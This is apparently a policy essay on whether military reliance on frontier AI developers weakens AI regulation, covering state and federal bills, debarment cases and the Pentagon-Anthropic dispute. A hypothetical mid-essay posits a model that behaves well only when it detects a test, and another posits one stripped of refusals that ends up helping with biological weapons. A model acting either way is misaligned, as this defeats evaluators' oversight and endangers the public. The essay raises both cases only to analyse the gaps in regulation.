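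A closing provision of SB 53 may matter more to military suppliers. The act does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. "Strictly" suggests that the developer must be unable to comply with both. But the Pentagon writes its own contracts, so it could add a secrecy term to an ordinary purchase agreement that bars a developer from sending California a required report. The developer would then be exempt from that requirement without a vote in any legislature.

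The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's exclusion for lawful federal activity. Its separate exceptions cover only university research and Empire AI, a public research consortium. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, legislators finished passing the amended act on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon's reliance on a single developer was then in the news. Legislators added no exception for military suppliers, but the bill had been drafted before the dispute became public.

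At the federal level, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats the exclusion for lawful federal activity and also loosens a publication rule for secret work. A developer normally has to publish a report on each new model by the time of its release. If it supplies the model under secrecy obligations for national security, it may delay publication until it first supplies the model to someone else. It still has to send the report to the Commerce Department, a civilian regulator, by the time of the secret delivery.

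The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, supply or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Developers that violated an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The bill does not exempt military suppliers from these orders or require the Pentagon's consent. However, an order may apply only to particular users or purposes, so the secretary could stop civilian sales of a dangerous model and let the armed forces keep it. The secretary would therefore decide on military exemptions case by case, under time pressure.

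The FRONTIER Act's definition of adequate safety could also favour military suppliers. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers at least every six months, judging whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition does not limit those benefits to civilian ones, so a developer could argue that its model's value to the armed forces justifies a risk that would be unacceptable in a purely commercial product. Military dependence could therefore lower the safety standard for suppliers even though the bill does not exempt them. The bill was still before House committees in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

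A draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

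Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's leaked draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Military dependence does not explain the draft's weakness well. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by the time the draft leaked, and Hashim blames Anthropic's business interests. The draft's high threshold would also protect a developer whether or not it had military customers.

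In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed stricter legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Congress would find it difficult to exempt military work from this wait, because the next model would serve both soldiers and civilians. An exemption for models with military users would free almost every large developer from the rule.

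### One base model, two versions

Suppose a developer trains one base model and makes two products from it. The civilian version is a chat assistant for customers in Europe and the United States. For the defence version, the developer trains the model further on military documents and removes some of its refusals so that it will help plan cyberattacks. It delivers this version to the Pentagon and a European army, which run it on classified networks and use it only for military purposes.

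| Duty | Civilian version | Defence version |
|---|---|---|
| EU: document the base model and, if it is among the most powerful, test it | Applies | The tests cover the shared base model, but probably not the later military training |
| EU: rules for high-risk uses | Apply | Do not apply |
| California and New York: follow a published safety framework | Applies | Applies, except to risks from lawful federal activity; the developer may redact secrets |
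| California and New York: report critical safety incidents | Applies | Applies to some incidents, but in California a federal contract may override it |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed): publish a report on the model | At release | The developer may delay publication if it sends the report to the Commerce Department |

The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants, apply from 2 December 2027, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a page by Modulos, which sells compliance software. The defence version of a product is more fully exempt from these rules than from any others. Most of the developer's duties still apply because the civilian version needs the same base model.

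The effect of the surviving duties depends on when a fault arises. Suppose the base model learns during its original training to behave well only when it detects a test. The developer has to look for such problems before it sells the chat assistant, and if it finds and corrects this one, the armed forces get the corrected model too. If the fault instead arises later, when the developer removes refusals for the defence version and the model also stops refusing to help make a biological weapon, the EU's tests of the civilian product would miss it. California's framework should cover it, but the public might see only a redacted account.

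Civilians could still be harmed if someone stole the defence version of a model, which would have fewer safeguards than the one on sale. California requires the developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, which may be too late to warn anyone. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. This would do more to protect the public from military models than a rule about how soldiers may use them.

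The example supports part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating developers. They want the law to cover a company's procedures as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets and watches for sabotage by its own staff. A company cannot easily apply these safeguards to civilian research but not to military research when the same engineers do both. They also suggest that annual research spending could decide which companies a law covers. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. It reserves its strictest duties for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $5 billion, and a military contract does not take a developer below either threshold.

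Rules about how AI is used are much easier to waive for the armed forces. If a country regulated only the uses of AI, a military exemption would leave the defence version of an AI system with no public rules beyond the general law that governs the armed forces.

### Does an exemption save a law or weaken it?

Legislators can remove a military objection to an AI law by exempting military uses. Such a law is unlikely to interrupt the supply of models to the armed forces, so the defence ministry has little reason to oppose what it requires of civilian products. The EU's AI Act is consistent with this. It imposes binding duties on developers and exempts military systems, although nobody can show that the member states would have rejected it without the exemption.

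Critics see the exemption as a gap that governments and companies can widen. According to the analysis on Verfassungsblog, national security, which the AI Act leaves to member states, is hard to separate from public security, which it does not. An intelligence service and a police force may use the same program to search for the same terrorist. The government has an incentive to describe the whole project as national security, especially if the act would otherwise restrict it. Other laws, such as those on human rights and data protection, may still apply even if the project is exempt.

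A gap in regulation can also open if a developer gives a powerful new model to intelligence agencies several months before selling it to anyone else. During those months, the model might count as exclusively for national security in Europe, and the developer could delay its public report under the FRONTIER Act. Developers do sometimes release a model to a small group of customers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, although that group was not limited to government agencies. A short delay in publishing the report does little harm if a civilian regulator has it. The delay matters more if the developer uses the model internally to build its successor, because the public would learn of the first model only when the second was nearly ready.

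The exemptions now in force relieve frontier developers of less regulation than critics' language suggests. People targeted by an army or watched by an intelligence agency lose almost all of the AI Act's protection. But the exemptions do little to weaken regulation of how OpenAI or Google trains its next model, because the main duties apply to a product that the company also sells to civilians. This would change if a law on training exempted any developer with a defence contract, but neither the state laws in force nor the FRONTIER Act does so.

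### Suspension, debarment and waivers

A company that breaks the law may face a fine, a court order or, if it sells to the US government, the loss of future contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing, lets agencies exclude companies in two ways. Debarment bans a company from new federal contracts for a fixed period, which generally should not exceed three years. Suspension is a temporary ban while officials investigate or a court case is under way. It normally lasts no more than 18 months unless legal proceedings have begun.

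Both measures usually apply across the whole federal government, whichever agency imposes them. The grounds include fraud, bribery, price-fixing and other conduct that shows a lack of business honesty. An AI developer that knowingly lied in a required safety report could plausibly qualify. Officials may exclude a single division and leave the rest of a company alone. They are supposed to do so to protect the government from an unreliable supplier, and the rules forbid them to use exclusion as punishment. Existing contracts normally continue. (The supply-chain-risk designation that the Pentagon used against Anthropic is a separate power and does not require misconduct.)

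An agency can still award a contract to an excluded company if its head finds a "compelling reason". The Pentagon's supplement to the rules has given four examples:

1. No other company can provide the goods or services.
2. The need is urgent.
3. The company has already reached an agreement with an agency over the same misconduct, and that agency decided not to exclude it.
4. National defence requires the government to keep doing business with the company.

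The first and last of these write military dependence into the enforcement rules. If only one company can supply what the armed forces need, officials can formally exclude it and keep buying from it. A waiver at least leaves a record of that choice, because an official has to give a written reason, while an agency that never opens a case leaves none.

### Boeing's launch units

In July 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units that built and sold rockets. Investigators had found that Boeing held thousands of pages of confidential Lockheed Martin documents while the two companies were competing in 1998 to launch military satellites. The Air Force also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed Martin.

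The suspension lasted about 20 months, until March 2005. During that time the Air Force granted waivers for some launches, including those of GPS satellites, and Boeing's other divisions continued to sell aircraft and weapons to the Pentagon. In 2006 the company paid $615 million to settle the government's claims over the launch documents and a separate scandal, its hiring of an Air Force official who had overseen its contracts.

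Boeing's case is evidence that the Pentagon sometimes punishes a supplier it needs. The Air Force imposed a serious penalty, a billion dollars of lost work, even though it depended on Boeing's rockets. It could do so because Lockheed Martin had a comparable rocket and could take over many of the launches. The Air Force waived the rule only where it judged that it had no substitute for Boeing.

The Air Force lost that freedom in December 2006, when Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. The Federal Trade Commission had found that this would reduce competition but accepted it with conditions, after the Pentagon said that the benefits to national security outweighed the harm. If the joint venture had then committed the same offence, the Air Force would have had no second company to move launches to.

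### The debate over "too big to debar"

Boeing's suspension is unusual enough that lawyers disagree about what normally happens. Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner gave the sceptical view in *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011), an article about the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. They observed that prosecutors were imposing record fines for bribery, yet agencies hardly ever debarred the large contractors that had paid the bribes. A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. They argued that it would fear losing its government contracts much more, but that the government depends on the largest contractors and does not want to disrupt its supplies.

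Jessica Tillipman replied in *A House of Cards Falls: Why "Too Big to Debar" Is All Slogan and Little Substance* (2012) that Stevenson and Wagoner treated debarment as a punishment, which the rules forbid. Officials must judge whether a company is responsible now. Tillipman argued that by the time a bribery case ends, a large company has often dismissed the managers involved and set up new controls, so excluding it would protect nobody. Agencies can also require reforms and outside monitoring through an agreement with the company. Automatic debarment might also discourage companies from reporting their own misconduct.

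The two sides agree that agencies rarely debar the largest contractors, but they disagree about why. The rate of debarment cannot settle the question, because large companies are harder to replace, as Stevenson and Wagoner stress, and can also afford the lawyers and compliance staff who make them look responsible again. A good test would compare large companies that had carried out similar reforms, some with close competitors and some without. If agencies excluded those with close competitors more often, dependence would be the better explanation.

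Individual cases support both sides. In March 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended IBM from new federal contracts, then lifted the ban after about a week. In November 2012 the EPA suspended BP, a major supplier of fuel to the Pentagon, after BP agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and that ban lasted more than 15 months. Large suppliers are therefore not immune from suspension, though the EPA may have found it easier to suspend BP because it was not the agency that needed the fuel.

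The argument applies differently to frontier developers. They earn so little from defence that debarment would hurt them much less than it would hurt a traditional arms manufacturer, though the damage could spread if it alarmed other customers. Debarment would also deprive the Pentagon of a model it might need. A fined developer can keep supplying the armed forces, so military dependence gives officials much less reason to avoid fines than to avoid bans.

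### Microsoft after the 2023 email intrusion

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge login credentials. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department was the first to notice, partly because it had paid Microsoft extra for detailed security logs.

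The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major incidents, published its report in April 2024. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors and that its security culture was inadequate. The board could only make recommendations. Microsoft promised to put security ahead of new features and tied part of its executives' pay to the results.

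The government did not suspend Microsoft, and the Pentagon considered buying more from it. In May 2024 Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt criticised a draft Pentagon plan to move its staff to a more expensive package of Microsoft software. They warned that the move would deepen the department's dependence on a company that had just failed to protect other agencies. Nearly every federal office used Microsoft's email and document software, and replacing it would have taken years.

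Dependence is a plausible reason for this mild response, but the government also had few clear legal grounds for a harsher one. The board had found carelessness, which alone does not usually justify debarment, since debarment mainly concerns dishonesty. No federal regulator had general authority over the security of cloud companies, so there was no obvious rule to enforce. The government also won some improvements as a customer, such as Microsoft's agreement after the intrusion to give customers many of the security logs it had previously charged for. Late in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission reportedly opened a broad antitrust investigation that included Microsoft's cloud and security products, so reliance on the company did not deter every regulator.

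### The review of SpaceX's contracts

SpaceX ended United Launch Alliance's hold on military launches in the 2010s and later itself became hard to replace. In June 2025 President Trump quarrelled with its chief executive, Elon Musk, and threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Officials then asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for details of their agreements with SpaceX. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July that the officials had concluded they could not cancel most of these contracts, because the Pentagon and NASA needed them.

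This is unusually direct evidence of dependence restraining a government. The president had publicly threatened SpaceX, and officials looked for a way to carry out the threat, but the lack of alternatives stopped them. The threat arose from the chief executive's quarrel with the president, and no agency had found that the company had broken procurement rules. Dependence therefore protected SpaceX from arbitrary treatment, which most people would consider a good result. It could also protect a company that deserved to lose its contracts.

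Safety regulators had been less restrained. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, grounded SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket for about two weeks in July 2024 after an engine failure in orbit. That September it proposed fines of $633,009 for alleged breaches of launch licences. The fines were tiny for a company of SpaceX's size and the grounding was short, but a civilian agency had stopped a launcher on which the armed forces relied without having to cancel any defence contracts.

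SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026. If xAI misled the government about the safety of a model, officials would have to decide whether to exclude only the AI business or its parent too. The Boeing case is a precedent for excluding only the AI business, which would let the Pentagon replace Grok with another model and keep using SpaceX's rockets.

### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is the clearest recent sign of active enforcement against frontier developers. In mid-October 2026, the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people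 at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

OpenAI is the more informative of the two cases because it shows that the commission was willing to investigate a company that the Pentagon was increasingly relying on. OpenAI had signed an agreement for classified networks in February, and ChatGPT had joined GenAI.mil only weeks before the subpoenas became public. By October the Pentagon had removed Anthropic's products, and the administration had spent much of the year in conflict with the company, so an investigation of Anthropic alone could have been part of that conflict.

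The investigation has not yet forced the commission to choose between protecting the public and meeting the needs of the armed forces. OpenAI can hand over documents without interrupting the supply of a model, so the Pentagon has little reason to object. In the Qualcomm case, a Pentagon under secretary gave evidence only after a judge had ordered the company to change how it did business. OpenAI would be in a comparable position if the commission sought an order requiring it to withdraw or redesign a model the military was using. The commission could avoid much of the conflict by asking for a fine or limiting the order to consumer products, but not if the fault lay in the base model that the consumer and military versions share.

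## When dependence leads governments to control developers

A government that cannot do without a supplier may try to control it instead of treating it leniently. Officials who fear losing a model have a reason to avoid upsetting its developer, but also a reason not to let the developer decide whether to supply it. Unlike other customers, a state can order a company to fill military orders first, buy shares in it, or bar other contractors from using its products.

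Greater government control over a developer can increase or reduce protection for the public. A government might force a developer to test its models for dangers to civilians, which would count against the claim that dependence weakens regulation. It might instead force the developer to lift limits on how soldiers can use the models, which would not count against that claim and could leave the public less protected than before.

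### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best test so far, because officials threatened both to compel the company and to exclude it. It began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her August 2026 ruling. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for any lawful purpose. Military users already had more freedom than civilian ones, and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis or offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

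Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons for both. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all Pentagon contracts for AI services. He told officials to put "any lawful use" language in each one, including those with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic.

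Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Lin's ruling, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any agency or military contractor. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

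The two threats rest on opposite views of Claude, one that it is indispensable and the other that it is dangerous. The threat to compel Anthropic is the clearest sign in the episode that dependence can make a government more coercive, because officials would have had little reason to make it if they could easily do without Claude.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and warned the company to be helpful during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

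Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, then completed a four-page memo on the risk on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin dates the order to remove Anthropic's products to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to 6 March.

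### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The extracts it published from the agreement allow the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. But OpenAI said the agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

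Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms differed most on uses that the law might permit. Anthropic wanted its bans to apply even if a use was legal. OpenAI's clause on weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed it. As further safeguards, OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. A few days later, after public criticism, it added a clause against deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed.

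Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because they can't see what happens on a classified network.

OpenAI's willingness to step in helps explain why the government never issued an order under the Defense Production Act. A buyer has most reason to compel a supplier when nobody else will do the work. Once another developer had accepted the term, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and still get a frontier model on the conditions it wanted. Its dependence on the industry gave it a reason to want control over how it used the models, but because it did not need Anthropic for long, it could get that control by changing suppliers.

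However, dependence cannot have started the dispute, because the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions in autumn 2025 and Michael has said he noticed only in January how much the military relied on Claude. Politics was also involved. Hegseth's January memo contrasted "utopian idealism" with realism, and Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Officials with these views might have made the same demand of a supplier they barely needed. Michael's discovery in January more plausibly explains why a disagreement over contract terms became urgent.

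### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The laws define supply-chain risk differently, but both let officials exclude a supplier to reduce it only if they first find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
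| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same acts of sabotage, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, more broadly |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September 2026) |

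Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising the Pentagon in public. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity and becoming hostile in the press. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret clearance.

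She also found that the government had not acted as if it really believed its stated fear that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Three days before the designation was announced, Hegseth had suggested that Anthropic was essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael thought a contract was close. Officials later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model.

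The government's technical case had also weakened by then. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers then raised the possibility that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not open bargaining over a contract. She added that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while serving as chief negotiator. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic.

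The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion of 25 September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks can create a supply-chain risk even if its intentions are good. The judges accepted that Anthropic's motives were noble but thought them irrelevant. On the point about installed models, they answered that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one in training.

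Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limited the law to subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

Because the two definitions differ, both rulings can stand. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government was responding to a refused contract term. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but contractors may still use Claude for other customers.

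On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later 17 former national security officials, including former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, supported the request (Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). They pointed out that no other appeals court can hear challenges under section 4713, so the ruling governs every defence contractor in the country. The court had not decided the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

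### Military need as an argument in court

Anthropic had already asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation until it ruled on the case. The judges refused in an order of 8 April, also titled *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could not recover, and that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", which they left for later. They decided the request by weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the harm of having a court manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The United States was fighting Iran at the time.

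The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The judges had decided only who would bear the burden of waiting, but their order is good evidence that a military's need for AI can influence a court.

That need worked against a developer here because the Pentagon wanted to drop it, but the same reasoning could protect a developer that the Pentagon wanted to keep. If a regulator ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model during a war, the company could ask a court to suspend the order, and a defence official could testify that troops would lose vital technology, much as Ellen Lord did for Qualcomm. Judges who compared the harms as the D.C. Circuit did might well grant the request. Such deference gives power to the Pentagon, and developers benefit from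 it only while the Pentagon supports them.

Judge Lin gave the war less weight. She blocked the section 3252 designation in March, during the same conflict. In August she noted that the government had followed her injunction for five months without showing any resulting harm to national security.

### Who should set the limits

A disagreement about who should decide how the armed forces use AI underlies the legal questions. The government says elected officials should decide, within the law. The argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and that missile manufacturers do not choose the targets.

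The government also worried that a contractual ban could disrupt an operation if the two sides interpreted it differently. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the resulting uncertainty. In his view, a company is free to criticise the government and refuse its business, but the Pentagon must be able to demand more from a supplier whose product is critical to its missions.

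Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. It presented its two bans as a judgement about what its product could safely do, which the maker of a model is better placed to know. It had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Claude's best-known refusals came at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to correct the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use of Claude in the operation that alarmed Michael.

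The government has the better argument about who should set the limits, because a company can change its rules whenever its owners or sales prospects change. But Anthropic has the better argument about the penalty, because the Pentagon could have ended its contract with the company and told contractors to use another model for military work. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had seriously considered a milder measure. The D.C. Circuit replied that a "clean break" avoided the delay of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That justifies removing Claude quickly from military work, but not the ban on all business with Anthropic, which the government itself stopped defending.

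### The weaknesses of regulation by contract

An "any lawful use" term can adequately replace a company's limits on military AI only if the law itself contains suitable limits. Congress has passed no general statute on autonomous weapons or on the use of frontier models for surveillance. The contract negotiators therefore had to settle questions that a legislature would normally decide.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who rejected the idea that some companies are "too big to debar", criticised regulation by contract in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. She considers procurement a poor way to make public policy because agreements between an agency and a supplier lack the public debate and democratic accountability of legislation. They also depend on the supplier being able to notice a breach and willing to object.

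The events of 2026 support her argument. The public learned of the disputed terms through leaks and company statements. The limits on the Pentagon's use of AI changed when it switched suppliers, though the danger to anyone under surveillance stayed the same. Anthropic could not have enforced its bans technically because it could not see how the military was using Claude. It could only complain, sue or stop supplying new versions. When one of its executives merely asked Palantir about an operation, Michael cited the question as evidence of a security risk.

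The D.C. Circuit's ruling further weakens this form of protection. A company that writes limits into a contract and openly enforces them may now count as a supply-chain risk for doing so. The change may also spread beyond the armed forces. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a standard clause that would let the government use AI products for any lawful purpose.

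Contracts can still be useful. OpenAI won some written limits, and an agency can set strict safety conditions when it wants to. But the Pentagon used its position as a buyer to remove conditions. It cared more about unrestricted access because it needed a model, and nobody in the negotiation represented the people the restrictions might have protected.

### Do procurement penalties discourage support for regulation?

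The dispute could also weaken regulation indirectly. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei told employees that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had supported AI regulation. If he was right, any developer that wants military customers has a reason to keep quiet about safety laws or oppose them.

According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, and that the intended audience was presumably other AI developers and defence contractors.

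Neither court, however, found that the government had punished Anthropic for supporting regulation. The speech Lin identified was Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon's position on military uses of AI. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim about regulation, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon thought essential. The history supports that narrow finding, since Anthropic had advocated AI safety measures for years when the Pentagon approved its models and signed an agreement with it in 2025.

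Anthropic continued to support mandatory tests, and Amodei proposed stricter legislation in November. Any discouraging effect would more likely appear among companies that watched the dispute and had more to lose, but there is little evidence of one. No frontier developer supported Anthropic under its own name in the D.C. Circuit. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity, and trade associations filed another. The developers may have feared the Pentagon, or they may simply not have wanted to help a competitor.

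A subtler effect is possible even if the D.C. Circuit was right. A developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms can support a testing law without losing anything, but it will be careful about legal limits on what the armed forces may do with AI.

### Two uses of the Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic's restrictions. The government had earlier used the same law to require safety reports. The act is best known for letting the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders. The Pentagon gives this priority to roughly 300,000 orders a year, most of them routine. In March 2020, Trump invoked the act to make General Motors produce ventilators for Covid-19 patients.

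It is uncertain whether this power could have forced Anthropic to comply. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. The two bans existed only in Anthropic's usage policy, so the Pentagon could have demanded the same software without them, but Anthropic could have answered that the policy was one of its regular terms. If the Pentagon had wanted a model retrained to refuse less, Anthropic could have said it supplied no such product. The government never issued the order, so no court had to decide the question.

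President Biden relied on a different part of the act, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence. His Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that California later adopted. They had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required such reports every quarter. One of its reasons was that the defence industry would need safe and reliable AI.

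The reporting requirement in Biden's order is the best American example of defence needs supporting a safety rule. The reports covered models that were almost entirely civilian and could reveal dangers to the public as well as to soldiers. But the connection with military dependence is weaker than it looks. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the administration had to rely on an existing statute, and the one it used required a link to national defence. The armed forces were also not yet using Claude when Biden signed the order.

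The reporting duty was also easy to remove. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the Commerce Department had completed its regulation. That summer the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers. The administration had the legal power to restore the reports as its dependence grew, but it did not. The next time officials raised the Defense Production Act with a developer, they wanted safeguards removed. These choices suggest that growing dependence did not lead the administration to protect the public.

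### Soft nationalization

Some writers expected the state to take much more control than this. Deric Cheng and colleagues set out a moderate form of this view in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), a report for the research group Convergence Analysis. They thought the United States was unlikely to take over AI companies outright, because it could satisfy its security concerns with less control. As models became more important, they expected it to combine smaller measures such as security requirements, oversight of research, limits on release and partial ownership. The companies would remain private but have less and less freedom to make their own decisions.

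Much of what has happened since fits this forecast. The government dictated terms of use to its suppliers and excluded one that refused. In June 2026 it restricted the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the forecast is hard to refute, because it covers so many measures that almost any new government action would seem to confirm it. It also does not predict who will benefit from the control.

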